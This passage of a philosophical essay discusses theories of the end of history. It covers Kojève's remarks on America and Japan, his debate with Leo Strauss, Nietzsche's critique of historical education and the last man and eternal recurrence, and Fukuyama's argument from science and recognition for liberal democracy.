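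The last example shows how little could count against Kojève's claim. The Nazis rejected human equality, and he still counted their rule as a stage on the way to it. A historian could explain almost any catastrophe this way afterwards. A principle that people came to prefer to equal recognition would refute him, and he could fairly say that the Nazis had not produced one, since they lost. But he wrote this after the war, and it is hard to see what he could have said in 1941.

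Kojève was also less settled about the date than his reputation suggests. The writer Roger Caillois, who heard him speak in 1937, remembered him saying that Hegel had been wrong by a century and that Stalin, not Napoleon, had ended history. In 1946 Kojève wrote that Hegel's philosophy was not yet true and that people would have to make it true by action. He even called the interpretation of Hegel a work of "political propaganda". The film theorist Wollen, in *On Gaze Theory*, reads him as placing the end in the future despite Jena. That reading fits these statements but not the later note, where Kojève reports that in 1948 he came to see the end of history as already present. Groys, in *Romantic Bureaucracy*, offers a way to reconcile the two positions by distinguishing the end of history from the end of historical processes, so that Jena could have settled the goal while leaving most of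 the work undone.

### Contented animals and Japanese snobs

Kojève discussed life after history in a 1946 footnote that became more famous than the lectures. He wrote that the disappearance of "Man" would not be a cosmic catastrophe. By "Man" he meant a being who fights and works to change what is given. Once there was nothing left to fight for, members of the species would live on as animals in harmony with nature and keep art, love, play and whatever else made them happy.

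In the note to the second edition, Kojève called this contradictory. If people turn back into animals, they will build as birds build nests and give concerts "after the fashion of frogs and cicadas". They will be content, but they could not be called happy. Their speech will be like the signals of bees, so they will lose the wisdom that history was supposed to produce. He no longer thought this return to animality was remote, and wrote that it had already begun. After comparing the United States with the Soviet Union on several journeys between 1948 and 1958, he had concluded that Russians and Chinese were simply Americans who were still poor, and that the "American way of life" was the life of the future. From a certain point of view, he wrote, America had reached the final stage of Marx's communism, since its people could take whatever they liked without working more than they wished. But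 America was not homogeneous by his own test, because its southern states still kept most black citizens from voting.

A visit to Japan in 1959 changed Kojève's mind. He thought the Japanese nobility had lived at the end of history for almost three centuries, with no wars at home or abroad. They neither fought nor worked, yet there was nothing animal about them. They devoted themselves to Noh theatre, the tea ceremony and flower arrangement, which had no purpose beyond their own form. Kojève called this snobbery and observed that no animal can be a snob. He now expected the West to become "Japanized" and people to remain human. Jacobs (2023), in *Introduction to Alexandre Kojève's "Moscow, August 1957"*, finds this second version less dramatic than the first but "just as bizarre", and Frost notes that scholars still disagree about how far he was joking.

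Kojève's remarks on Japanese snobbery, whether or not he was joking, address a serious difficulty. Bataille had asked him in a letter whether people's drive to oppose what exists disappears when they have nothing more to do, or survives as "unemployed negativity". Bataille offered himself as an example of its survival. Edgardo Castro reads Japanese snobbery as Kojève's way of giving this drive something to do.

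Japan is a poor test case, though. Its long peace depended on closed borders and hereditary ranks, so the country was neither universal nor homogeneous, and Kojève admitted that inequality persisted there. He thought any Japanese person could commit a "gratuitous" suicide out of pure snobbery, with an aeroplane or a torpedo in place of the samurai's sword. But the pilots he had in mind died fighting for their state in a world war, which is historical action. The case shows at most that an upper class can live without war and stay civilised.

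### Strauss and the tyranny without an exit

Leo Strauss, a German-born political philosopher who taught in the United States, was Kojève's friend and his most formidable critic. In 1948 he published *On Tyranny*, a commentary on a dialogue by the Greek writer Xenophon in which a poet advises a tyrant. Kojève reviewed the book, Strauss replied in a "Restatement", and they continued the argument in letters.

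Kojève and Strauss disagreed about what philosophers need. Kojève argued that someone alone with a theory cannot tell his own certainty from a madman's, and that a circle of friends may share a prejudice. He thought philosophers therefore have to persuade the world, and that their ideas prove true when statesmen build a lasting order on them. *The Long View*, a blog review of the debate, quotes his conclusion that the wise man can come only after a tyrant has created the final state by revolution. Strauss thought that philosophers want understanding for its own sake and can do without the world's recognition. Kojève answered that nobody can prove this, because philosophers get recognition anyway. But receiving recognition does not show that they sought it. The dispute matters beyond philosophers because equal recognition can satisfy everyone only if recognition is what everyone most wants.

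Strauss also found the argument circular. If historical success is the test of truth, Kojève could apply that test only once history had ended, which is what he had to show. Strauss added that people often act unreasonably, so they might be dissatisfied in the final state even if they had every reason to be satisfied. People capable of great deeds would have nothing left to do, and the rest would live like Nietzsche's last man, who wants only comfort. Strauss thought that some would rebel without any programme, and that such a "nihilistic revolution" might be the only noble act still possible. Frost finds this passage striking because earlier in the same book Strauss had criticised the warlike men he now relied on.

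Strauss's fear of a world tyranny is a stronger argument. The wise are few and do not want to rule, so the ruler of the final state would probably be unwise. Every earlier tyranny had a border that its victims could hope to cross. Frost compares this with a passage in which the historian Edward Gibbon called the Roman Empire "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. In the divided Europe of Gibbon's own day, a fugitive could find refuge with a neighbouring king. The objection holds even if Kojève was right about what people want. A world state might recognise everyone equally for a century and then be seized by a usurper, with no other state to shelter his victims or resist him. Kojève would have to reply that a satisfied population produces no usurpers, which assumes that no ambitious person remains dissatisfied.

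In Frost's reconstruction, Kojève could answer the threat of revolt by saying that a successful rebellion would only restart history, which would then lead to the same end. Strauss anticipated this reply and asked whether repeating history would not be better than an endless inhuman peace, since people enjoy every spring even though they know winter will return.

Frost doubts that Strauss ever received a direct answer about the last man, but a letter Kojève wrote in 1950 comes close to one. *Okay, who's heard of Alexander Kojeve?* (2012), a blog post on the debate, quotes his description of the final state, where healthy "automata" would be satisfied by "sports, art, eroticism" and the sick would be locked up. The tyrant would become a mere administrator. Kojève thus granted that these people would not be human in the old sense, and he was not troubled by it. Frost makes a more attractive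 case for him, arguing that most people would gladly give up courage on the battlefield for an end to poverty and exhausting labour, and that few of them would accept Strauss's view of what they had lost. That is probably true, but it does not address the confinement of the sick. Somebody would have to decide who is sick, and patients would have nowhere to appeal because the final state would have nothing outside it.

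### Hegel without God, and without war

In 1948 Kojève told the Vietnamese philosopher Tran Duc Thao that he had used Hegel's text to teach his own theory of human beings and that what Hegel had meant mattered little to him. The struggle between master and slave takes up only a small part of the *Phenomenology*, but Kojève made it the key to the whole book. Riley reports that even readers who consider Kojève's lectures a modern classic call them one-sided. Kojève also removed God from Hegel's account, in which history reconciles human beings with God and nature. He held that people make history entirely by themselves and that nature remains alien to them. *Desire for Hegel* (2024) adds that he brought Hegel's view of the self very close to Nietzsche's and set aside absolute spirit, Hegel's term for spirit as it knows itself in art, religion and philosophy. These are good reasons not to use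 Kojève as a guide to Hegel, but they do not refute his argument about recognition, which Fukuyama later borrowed.

Hegel and Kojève differed most sharply over war. Hegel expected wars to continue and thought they kept a people healthy, as the wind keeps the sea from going foul. His modern state was one among many and kept its ranks and estates, so Frost finds Kojève's final order closer to Kant than to Hegel. Kojève wrote in the footnote of 1946 that the end of history means, in practice, "the disappearance of wars and bloody revolutions". He thought fighting could continue as long as some people still lived under the old principles, but would stop when everyone enjoyed equal recognition, because they would have nothing left to fight about. But people who fully respect one another can still fight over water, which is why Kojève also had to promise that the final state would be rich.

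## Nietzsche: the harm done by believing that one lives at the end

Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900), from whom Leo Strauss took the figure of the last man, argued that people who believe history has ended become spectators, though he never claimed that it had ended. He first made this argument in *On the Use and Abuse of History for Life* (1874), also translated as *On the Uses and Disadvantages of History for Life*.

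After Prussia defeated France and united Germany in 1871, Nietzsche feared that Germans thought their culture perfect. Vincent Lê's *Badauderie or Death*, published by un Projects, quotes his 1873 complaint that they believed "everything of any consequence has long been discovered and accomplished". Nietzsche's example was the theologian David Friedrich Strauss (no relation to Leo Strauss), whom he treated as a typical "philistine", someone who finds it more comfortable to think the answers have been found than to keep looking for them.

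Nietzsche's 1874 essay continued this attack. The Hedgehog Review's *The Use and Abuse of History* (2022) calls it a manifesto against the "history-besotted culture of the German Empire" and notes that Nietzsche was not writing to modern readers. He knew that culture from the inside, as a professor of classical philology who, according to *Personal Context*, a study of the essay's background, had been writing about history for more than half his life.

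### Three uses of the past

Nietzsche began by contrasting cattle, which forget each moment as it passes and seem happy, with human beings, who cannot leave the past behind. He thought that people also need to forget, because an artist at work or a general in battle could never act without ignoring most of what he knows. Someone who could forget nothing would be like someone who could never sleep. Every living thing therefore needs a horizon, a line beyond which it does not look, though stronger people can take in more of the past without harm. But nobody becomes fully human without using the past, so Nietzsche held that remembering and forgetting are equally necessary to health.

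Nietzsche distinguished three healthy uses of history. People who want to do something great use it in a *monumental* way, as a source of examples. Nietzsche supposed that a hundred people had carried the culture of the Renaissance, which suggested that a hundred might renew Germany's. The comparison gives people courage because it leaves out the differences between the two cases, but this omission also makes it dangerous. Fanatics can find models for assassinations and wars in the past, and people who create nothing can hold up the old masterpieces against anyone who attempts a new one.

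*Antiquarian* history comes from love of one's origins. A man reads the walls and festivals of his town like a diary of his own youth, and this attachment can make a hard life in a poor place worth living. In time, though, he may revere everything old because it is old and treat anything new as an enemy. People then need *critical* history, in which they put an inherited privilege or a dynasty on trial and condemn it so that they can live without it. But they are themselves products of the past they condemn, and though they can train themselves in new habits, these are usually weaker than the old ones.

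In each case people turn to the past because they need something from it. Nietzsche thought his contemporaries had lost this connection once scholars made history a science and piled up knowledge that nobody had felt the lack of. He compared the educated German to a snake that has swallowed a whole rabbit and lies in the sun, avoiding every unnecessary movement. He listed five harms that follow from such an excess:

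- It weakens people's personalities. They ask history what they ought to feel, and even a war makes little impression on them, because it has become reading matter before it is over.
- It lets an age think itself more just than any earlier one, when its historians are often merely indifferent to what they describe.
- It keeps people from maturing. Teachers rush the young through thousands of years until nothing surprises them, and they conclude that since customs have always differed, their own do not matter.
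- It spreads the belief that humanity is old and that the living are latecomers, or "epigones", the lesser successors of greater people.
- It leads an age to regard itself with irony and then with cynicism, until people settle for a clever selfishness.

### Born with grey hair

The belief that one is a latecomer comes closest to a belief in the end of history. Nietzsche recalled an ancient Greek prophecy that people would one day be born with grey hair, and he thought that a historical education had this effect. Old people look back, take stock of their lives and find comfort in memories. If humanity is old, these are the right occupations for everyone, and it is too late to do anything better than learn what others have done. When people who believe this do act, they immediately analyze what they did as history, which prevents it from having any further effect.

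One of Nietzsche's two arguments against this belief was that two thousand years is only about thirty-four consecutive lives of sixty years each. He thought it absurd to suppose that humanity had passed from youth to old age in so short a time. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that humanity is old from the length of recorded history, because nobody can say whether something is old without knowing how long such things last.

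Nietzsche also argued that the belief came from Christianity. Medieval Christians expected the world to end soon and God to judge it. He thought modern historians no longer expected this but still behaved as if theirs were the last age and had the task of judging all the others. He called history "a disguised theology", 75 years before Löwith made a similar charge. This origin may explain why people hold the belief on such poor evidence, though it does not refute it.

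Nietzsche thought that the sense of coming late could do good as well as harm. People who see themselves as heirs of something astonishing may feel a duty to live up to it, and he allowed that this thought, "nobly thought out", could give a people hope. In his account, the Greeks mastered an inherited confusion of Babylonian, Lydian and Egyptian forms by asking what they themselves needed, and went on to become models for others. Coming late is harmful, then, when people take it to mean that nothing remains for them to do.

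### Hegel, Hartmann and the worship of success

Nietzsche thought the belief that one lives at the end of history became most dangerous when latecomers took pride in it. They could then claim that everything earlier had happened in order to produce them, instead of lamenting that they came last. He blamed Hegel for teaching Germans to think this way, and joked that for Hegel the summit of world history coincided with his own life in Berlin. This is unfair to Hegel, who expected history to continue in America. Nietzsche partly admitted this when he wrote that Hegel ought to have called everything after himself superfluous, but had not.

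In Nietzsche's view, Hegel taught people to admire the "power of history". If reason governs history, then whatever wins must have been rational, and anyone who resists it is resisting reason. People who believe this end up accepting every power, whether it is a government, public opinion or a majority. Nietzsche's counterexample was the painter Raphael, who died in his thirties. An apologist for history will say that Raphael had already expressed everything in him. The apologist cannot know this, and says it only because he needs to see the death as acceptable. Nietzsche answered that Raphael should not have died. He thought that all virtue begins by setting what ought to be against what happened.

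Nietzsche was right that "this had to happen" does not imply "it is good that this happened". Hegel connected the two through God's providence, but some later readers, including Kojève, stopped appealing to providence and still approved of what had happened. A defender of Hegel can fairly reply that explaining a victory is different from applauding it, but Hegel still gave the victims no ground for objecting to the result.

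Eduard von Hartmann offered a gloomier version of the same idea in *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), the book that made him famous. In Hartmann's system, as *The Eternal Return* (D'Iorio, 2014) describes it, the world began when a blind will started to will for no reason, and it contains more pain than happiness. A rational principle, which Hartmann called the idea, has been working to undo this mistake by making human beings conscious. They pass through three stages of illusion about happiness until they want only painless sleep. Then they decide together to stop willing, and the universe ends.

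Although Hartmann was a pessimist, he told his readers to give themselves wholly to life and its pains, because only the "world process" could bring redemption. Nietzsche pretended to take the book for a brilliant parody. He pointed out that under this doctrine the modern person has nothing to do except go on living as before and "continue reading the newspapers which he has been reading", and the only sin is to live differently. Hartmann's pessimism and Hegel's confidence thus have the same practical result, because both make the present a necessary stage that nobody should resist. Nietzsche replied that humanity's goal cannot lie in its end, "but only in its highest examples", and such people can appear in any century.

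### Does knowing history make people passive?

Nietzsche offered little evidence for his claim about passivity beyond his impression of educated Germans. They had just fought three wars in seven years and founded a state, which fits poorly with passivity. He could answer that he was talking about culture, where they mostly imitated others. Marxists are harder for him to explain, because they believed that history had a necessary course and still organised parties and made revolutions.

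The difference may be that Marxists placed the final stage ahead of them. People who expect a great change can work for it, while people who think the great changes are over have nothing comparable to work for. If so, the harm comes from a belief about one's own position in history and not from historical knowledge. Nietzsche tended to conflate the two, but a person can believe that everything is settled, or that nothing is, with or without knowing much history. He also wrote that only strong personalities can bear history and that it obliterates the weak. This suggests that weakness may come first and that retreating into the past may be a symptom of it.

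Nietzsche did not keep to the essay's position. Near its end he admits that it shows the faults it attacks, including immaturity and a slide from irony into cynicism. D'Iorio warns against treating it as a guide to his mature view of time, because he gradually gave up its main claims. In 1883, Nietzsche described his early work as a deliberate belief in illusion, meant to serve as the basis of a culture. He had already described, in *The Gay Science* (1882), a person who could feel the whole history of humanity as his own, with all its griefs and defeats, and still greet the next morning. Such a person would know a happiness nobody has yet known. Instead of wanting people to know less history, the later Nietzsche thus wanted people who were strong enough to bear it.

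### The last man

Nietzsche gave the latecomer a more memorable form in the prologue of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, whose first part appeared in 1883. After ten years alone in the mountains, the sage Zarathustra comes down to a town where a crowd is waiting for a tightrope walker. He tells them about the overman, a being as far above humans as humans are above apes, and they laugh. He then appeals to their pride in being educated by describing the most contemptible creature he can think of, expecting them to recoil. This creature is the last man, or "last human being" in recent translations, since the German *Mensch* covers both sexes.

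Nietzsche's last man wants warmth, health and good digestion, and he has left the regions where life was hard. He works because work entertains him, but takes care that it does not tire him. He takes a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams, and a larger dose at the end for a pleasant death. He has given up wealth and poverty, ruling and obeying, because they are all too much trouble. Everyone wants the same things, and anyone who feels differently goes to the madhouse voluntarily. "We invented happiness," the last men say, and blink. They also know everything that has ever happened and mock it endlessly, so they have the historical education that Nietzsche had attacked nine years earlier.

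The crowd interrupts with delight, asks Zarathustra to turn them into last men, and tells him he can keep the overman. His appeal fails because it depends on his listeners feeling contempt for themselves, which the last man he describes can no longer do. To find the last man contemptible, they would have to measure him against something higher, but they measure him by comfort, and he lives very comfortably.

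Some of the details in Zarathustra's speech probably came from Hartmann. In his 1874 essay, Nietzsche quoted Hartmann's forecast of the "maturity of humanity", when every worker would live comfortably with enough leisure to develop his mind, geniuses would no longer be needed, and art would be something like an evening farce for a Berlin stockbroker. The speech looks very much like the same forecast, described by someone who was disgusted by it.

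The text supports reading the last man as a forecast, a warning or a provocation. Zarathustra announces that the time of the last man is coming and calls his kind ineradicable, which sounds like a prediction. But he also tells the crowd that their soil is still rich enough for a tall tree and that they still have chaos in them, which would be pointless if the outcome were certain. He also openly intends the speech to sting them. "Warning" fits best, because it explains why he urges them to set themselves a goal while they still can. The speech is too vague to test as a forecast, since he gives no date and doesn't explain how people would become last men.

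Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America*, had given such an account more than forty years earlier. In Nyirkos's summary, Tocqueville thought that equality would remove birth, military virtue and cultural eminence as marks of distinction and leave only money. People would chase it constantly, making society both agitated and monotonous: "only the name of the actors is different; the play is the same". Nyirkos compares this picture with Nietzsche's last man and finds Nietzsche's more pessimistic. It is also less like any society that has existed, because the last men have stopped trying to get rich, while Tocqueville's citizens still compete.

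### Is contentment a defect?

An obvious objection is that there is nothing wrong with the last man and Nietzsche simply dislikes him. The last man is safe, gets on with his neighbours and has what he wants. Most people in history would have changed places with him. Nietzsche's remarks about ordinary people make one suspect that his dislike is an aristocrat's taste. In 1874 he wrote that the masses deserved a glance only as blurred copies of great men, as resistance to them and as their tools, and that otherwise "the devil and statistics" could take them.

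His defenders can answer that the prologue does not depend on this contempt. When the tightrope walker falls and lies dying, he says that he is hardly more than an animal taught to dance by blows and scraps of food. Zarathustra replies that he made danger his profession and that there is nothing contemptible in that, then carries the body away to bury it himself. Zarathustra honours the man's willingness to risk something for a task. This quality cannot be aristocratic in the usual sense, because the tightrope walker has no rank, wealth or education, and he failed.

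One need not be an aristocrat to see that the last man's inability to find fault with himself is also a real defect. A doctor who could never be ashamed of careless work would go on being careless, and a parent who was never dissatisfied with himself would not become a better one. A whole society of such people could not notice that it had gone wrong, because the only people able to point this out would have committed themselves to the madhouse.

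But this shows only that people need standards they can fall short of, not that warmth, health and peace destroy those standards. Hard lives have mostly left people tired, and a good deal of art and science has come from people with private incomes. Nietzsche would need some reason to think that comfort causes the other traits he describes, and in the prologue he only presents them together. Someone could accept his criticism of self-satisfaction and still want everyone to have a warm house.

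### Eternal recurrence

Nietzsche needed an alternative to the idea that history leads somewhere and stops. In August 1881, while walking by a lake in the Swiss Alps, he thought he had found one in eternal recurrence, the idea that everything that happens has already happened and will happen again, in the same order and without end. *Loving the Eternal Recurrence* (2019) quotes his first published statement of it, from *The Gay Science*. A demon visits you at your loneliest and tells you that you will have to live your life again "innumerable times", with every pain, every joy and even the spider in the moonlight. Nietzsche asks whether you would curse the demon or call him a god.

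Nietzsche was adapting Hartmann again. As D'Iorio shows, Hartmann had imagined Death offering a healthy, comfortable man the chance to live his life over with no memory of the first time. Hartmann doubted that the man would accept, and concluded that life is not worth having. In 1874 Nietzsche had already imagined asking his acquaintances a similar question, whether they would like to relive the past ten or twenty years. He thought most would refuse, some because they expected the next twenty to be better. The demon's question rules out that reason. If the same life returns for ever, no later period will make up for this one, and whoever says yes must find the life worth living as it is.

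Recurrence also began as a theory about the universe. Hartmann worried that once the world had ended, the will might start it again, and he gave this an even chance each time. He calculated that the chance of *n* restarts is (½)ⁿ, which falls quickly enough to be reassuring. But that is the chance of a whole run of restarts, and after any number of them the chance of one more is still a half.

The philosopher Otto Caspari attacked the scheme more directly, in a book that Nietzsche read that summer. Caspari argued that if the past is infinite and the world could reach a final state, it would have done so long ago and nothing would be here now. Since things are still happening, either there is no final state or the whole process has repeated countless times. Caspari found endless repetition so repugnant that he treated it as a refutation of Hartmann. Nietzsche accepted it, reasoning in his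 notebooks that a finite amount of force can take only a limited number of arrangements, so all of them must recur in infinite time.

This argument fails because a finite system need not repeat itself. The German sociologist Georg Simmel showed in 1907 that even three wheels turning at suitably chosen steady speeds will never return to their starting position. Nor does anyone know that the past is infinite, and a universe that keeps expanding would not return to earlier states. Many scholars therefore set the cosmology aside and keep the demon's question. D'Iorio objects that the 1881 notebook contains serious arguments and that Nietzsche planned a scientific treatise. D'Iorio is probably right about what Nietzsche believed, but the demon's question about one's own life does not depend on the physics.

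The question has a different weakness as a test of character, because a last man would presumably be happy to have his pleasant days again and so seems to pass. Nietzsche anticipated this, noting in 1883 that the doctrine would please the "rabble" first. In *Zarathustra* a dwarf and some animals accept it easily, while Zarathustra needs years and falls ill for eight days. According to D'Iorio, the doctrine is harder to accept the more historical sense a person has. The dwarf accepts it easily because he wants nothing, and the animals because they remember nothing. Someone who knows the history of humanity has to want all of it back, including the massacres, because saying yes to a single joy means saying yes to everything connected with it. This rescues the test but makes it extremely severe, and one may wonder whether anybody ought to pass. Nietzsche confessed in a notebook that he did not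 want his own life again.

### A new grand story?

Nietzsche mocked people who saw history as a process with a goal, and then had Zarathustra announce that the overman is "the meaning of the earth". Zarathustra's sequence of worm, ape, human and overman looks like another universal history. Nietzsche's sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, read it roughly that way in her introduction to *Thus Spake Zarathustra*. She described the overman as a type that new values could produce "within a calculable period of time", much as Christian values had replaced those of Greece and Rome.

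Other passages count against her reading. Zarathustra says that what is great in human beings is that they are "a bridge and not a purpose", and he praises people who spend themselves on something beyond them. If creating beyond oneself is what matters, an overman who stopped doing so would in effect have become a last man. D'Iorio defines the overman by an attitude, as someone who can say yes to the return of everything, carry the weight of history and still shape the future. *Nietzsche's Existential Imperative* supports this by arguing that belief in recurrence does not produce overmen, because it expresses an attitude that a person has already achieved. On this reading, no mechanism leads from one stage of history to the next, so there is no grand story in Hegel's sense.

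The defence works better for recurrence than for the overman. Zarathustra describes humanity as a rope between animal and overman, so readers can reasonably take the overman as a destination. But if everything returns, reaching the overman would not be final, because the apes and the last men would return too. The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze tried to avoid this by arguing that recurrence is selective and that the small, petty man does not return. D'Iorio traces this reading to a single note in an unreliable edition, where the French translator had left out the words "for me", which made Nietzsche appear to reject the idea of a cycle. In the manuscript, Nietzsche was criticising another writer's version of it. Everywhere else he wrote that the same things return, "in the greatest and smallest respects", and Zarathustra has to accept the last man's return too.

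## Fukuyama: liberal democracy as the final form of government

Fukuyama took the claim that history had ended from Kojève and his main doubt about it from Nietzsche. He was deputy director of policy planning at the US State Department when *The National Interest*, a foreign-policy magazine, published his essay "The End of History?" in the summer of 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell.

### The claim of 1989

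Fukuyama (1989) wrote in *End of History* that the world might be witnessing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution". He meant that liberal democracy no longer had a rival that claimed to be a higher ideal of government and that people everywhere might adopt. For this to be true, other countries only had to stop claiming to represent a different and higher form of society. He doubted that the Soviet Union or China would become liberal democracies in the foreseeable future. But Marxist principles no longer guided policy in Beijing, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had let Russians say openly that their system had failed.

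Fukuyama wrote that many countries were still "in history", and he expected terrorism, wars of national liberation and perhaps more ethnic violence. But he thought large wars were becoming less likely, because they require large states in the grip of an ideology, and those seemed to be disappearing.

Fukuyama counted a doctrine as a rival to liberalism only if it had an important movement behind it and a programme for organising society. Fascists had offered a strong state and an exclusive nation as the cure for liberal weakness and selfishness. Fukuyama argued that people abandoned fascism after 1945 because it had brought ruin, not because it revolted them. Communists had claimed that liberal societies could never resolve the conflict between capital and labour. He replied that the West had largely resolved it, and he blamed the poverty of black Americans on the legacy of slavery, not on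 liberalism. This reply is weak, because American liberal institutions had failed to remove that legacy in more than a century. He thought that an Islamic state had little appeal for non-Muslims, and that most nationalists wanted only independence from another people, which is compatible with a liberal constitution.

On Fukuyama's account, fascism lost its appeal because it lost a war, which implies that it might have kept its appeal by winning. Nietzsche had accused Hegel's followers of worshipping success in just this way. Fukuyama acknowledged the problem in his 1992 book. One can treat history as a market in which forms of government compete, but a government that has survived so far may not satisfy anyone. Europe looked stable just before 1789, as did Iran in the 1970s and Eastern Europe in the 1980s. People may be calm because they are content or because the police are effective. Fukuyama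 concluded that telling these apart requires an account of what human beings permanently want, though he later made an exception for technology that could change human nature.

Fukuyama distinguished problems from contradictions. Crime and budget deficits are problems, because a government can deal with them without changing its principles. A contradiction makes people so discontented that the system loses its legitimacy and collapses. On this definition, history has ended if liberal democracy has problems but no contradictions.

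### What science explains

The book gives two explanations of history's direction. The first starts from modern natural science, the one large human activity that almost everyone agrees is cumulative. Fukuyama argued that science pushes all societies in the same direction through war and economic growth.

Zulu spears were no match for British rifles, however brave the warriors. A state that wants to stay independent therefore has to acquire its rivals' weapons, which also requires engineers, schools, taxes and a central government strong enough to override tribes and provinces. After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena, the Prussians introduced universal conscription. The Japanese saw from American naval guns how far behind they were, and replaced their samurai with a conscript army and their temple schools with compulsory state education. Fukuyama thought Gorbachev's first reforms had a similar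 motive, because Soviet leaders feared falling behind in microelectronics.

Economic growth has much the same effect without the threat of invasion. Firms that want to produce more divide the work into specialised tasks and hire people for their skills rather than their family connections. They need workers who can read, move house and learn a new job. Cities grow, and clans and village patrons lose influence. The share of Spain's population working in agriculture fell from half in 1950 to 21 per cent in 1970. Fukuyama remarked that a new Franco could no longer have recruited an army, because the landowners had lost their peasants. He gave a similar explanation for the failure of apartheid in South Africa, whose rulers needed black industrial workers but tried to keep them in the countryside.

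This process also favours capitalism. Central planners could take a country to roughly the industrial level of Europe in the 1950s, but they could not run an economy that depended on information and constant innovation. A government with oil can hold out for a while by buying what its own people cannot make, as Iran's did. Fukuyama considered whether a nuclear war might reverse the process. He thought it could do so only by destroying the idea of science, because otherwise the survivors would rebuild science, and the kind of society that goes with it, within a few generations.

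This part of the argument is persuasive but limited. As Fukuyama admitted, it covers only the four centuries or so since the discovery of the scientific method. It also explains office work better than voting.

### Why growth does not require democracy

Rich countries tend to be democracies, as the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset showed in 1959. Franco's development minister reportedly said that Spain would be ready for democracy when income per head reached $2,000. Income per head was $2,446 in 1974, the year before Franco died. Fukuyama accepted the correlation but found the usual explanations for it unsatisfactory.

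The sociologist Talcott Parsons had argued that only democracy can settle the conflicts of a complex society. Fukuyama replied that this is true when groups already accept the same rules and disagree about money. Two peoples who claim the same territory cannot settle their dispute by meeting halfway, and a powerful class can use democracy to protect itself. In the Philippines, landowning families controlled the elected legislature and blocked the land reform that a dictator might have forced through. Other writers held that democracy arises when exhausted rival elites agree to hold elections. But such a truce lasts only until one elite is strong enough to break it.

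Fukuyama found more truth in the view that industry produces an educated middle class that wants political rights. But a Taiwanese student who goes home from California a convinced democrat did not learn his politics from his engineering courses. In other periods, students returned from the West convinced that the future belonged to communism or fascism.

Fukuyama thought a country that wanted only growth would do best with free markets under an authoritarian government, which can ignore workers in declining industries and hold down wages. He cited figures for 1961 to 1968, when a group of conservative dictatorships grew by 5.2 per cent a year and the developing world's democracies by 2.1 per cent. These figures cover too few countries and too short a period to show that democracy slows growth, but he needed to show only that growth does not depend on democracy, and a few successful dictatorships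 are enough for that. The Americans and the French had also made their democratic revolutions before they industrialised.

### The part of the soul that gets angry

Something other than economics must therefore explain why people want democracy, and Fukuyama found it in Plato's *Republic*. Socrates tells of Leontius, who passes some corpses near the public executioner and wants to look at them. He is disgusted with himself and covers his face, but finally runs up to them and curses his own eyes for wanting to look. If he were only torn between two desires, he would have no reason to be angry with himself once the stronger had won. Socrates concludes that the soul has a third part besides desire and reason, which he calls *thymos*, or spiritedness.

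Fukuyama understood thymos as the part of a person that assigns value to things, beginning with oneself. People feel anger when others treat them as worth less than they believe they are, shame when they fall short of their own standard, and pride when others judge them rightly. The desire for recognition grows out of thymos, because people find it hard to be sure of their worth if nobody else agrees.

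Fukuyama's best modern example comes from Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who became president. A greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among his onions and carrots. He cares nothing about the workers and displays the sign only to show the authorities that he is obedient. But he would be ashamed to display a more honest sign saying that he obeys because he is afraid. The slogan lets him hide his humiliation from himself. Fukuyama inferred that even a timid man with no political ambitions thinks of himself as more than a frightened animal.

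Thymos often looks like greed. Strikers want more money, but they also think their employer is insulting them, which is why they hate a strikebreaker more than the manager. By 1989, East Germans had lived for decades with shortages and without political freedom. Yet in Fukuyama's account, they were most enraged when they saw the house of their former leader, Erich Honecker, on television. Although it was no grander than the house of a well-off citizen of Hamburg, it angered them because he had preached equality.

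Fukuyama coined words for two forms of the desire for recognition. *Isothymia* is the desire to be recognised as other people's equal, and *megalothymia* is the desire to be recognised as their superior. A tyrant who enslaves a neighbouring people shows megalothymia, and so does a pianist who wants to be known as the best interpreter of Beethoven. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, the founders of English liberalism, hoped to replace such pride with a sensible concern for safety and property. The framers of the American constitution thought they could not get rid of it, so they gave ambitious people offices from which to check one another.

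### What equal rights are meant to satisfy

Fukuyama took from Kojève the argument that masters and slaves both fail to get the recognition they want. He used it to explain why forms of government other than liberal democracy do not last. A monarchy or an aristocracy recognises one person or a few at everyone else's expense.

Fascists wanted a state that reserved citizenship for one nation or race. Such a state extends recognition to more people but bases it on an accident of birth. Other nations then demand the same recognition, and the old fight between would-be masters resumes between whole peoples. Communists promised equality to everyone, but in practice they made people sign denunciations and put up slogans in exchange for a refrigerator or a holiday in Bulgaria, so citizens had to give up their self-respect to lead a normal life.

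A liberal democracy is supposed to avoid these defects by recognising people simply as human beings and giving them rights on that basis. Anyone who harms a child born in such a country faces prosecution, whether the child is rich or poor. Later the child may own property, publish opinions, practise a religion and help choose the government. Recognition is mutual, since the state grants these rights and citizens accept its laws. Fukuyama pointed out that women and black Americans sought the vote both to protect their incomes and as a sign of equal worth. He gives a similar account of rights in his 2026 memoir, according to a review in the American magazine Reason.

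Fukuyama also called recognition the "missing link" between capitalism and democracy. Industry needs educated workers, and as people become better educated and less poor, they demand recognition from their government as well as more wealth.

### The argument as a whole

Fukuyama's case comes down to five premises:

- Science accumulates, and no society that wants safety or wealth can do without it.
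- Societies that use science become urban, educated and, in the end, capitalist.
- All people want recognition of their worth, and educated and prosperous people demand it as equal citizens.
- Liberal democracy satisfies this desire better than any other form of government can.
- A form of government is final if it leaves no basic human desire so unsatisfied that people will overthrow it.

If they are all true, most societies should eventually arrive at liberal democracy and have no good reason to leave it.

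Fukuyama's argument depends most on the premise that liberal democracy satisfies the desire for recognition. Without this premise, liberal democracy might be only one more stage, which people prefer for now because they compare it with monarchy and communism. Science could continue to make societies alike and still lead them to something other than liberal democracy.

The weakest premise is that education and prosperity lead people to demand recognition as equal citizens. McCarney finds the economic part of the case consistent but also thinks the step to democracy is less secure. When Fukuyama discussed the Taiwanese student, he argued that education spreads whatever political ideas are in fashion. Yet his account depends on education teaching people that they are free and equal. He replied that modern schools teach this by no accident, because such ideas grew out of the experience of people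 who lacked freedom. But he described communism as having the same origin, so that origin does not show which idea will win.

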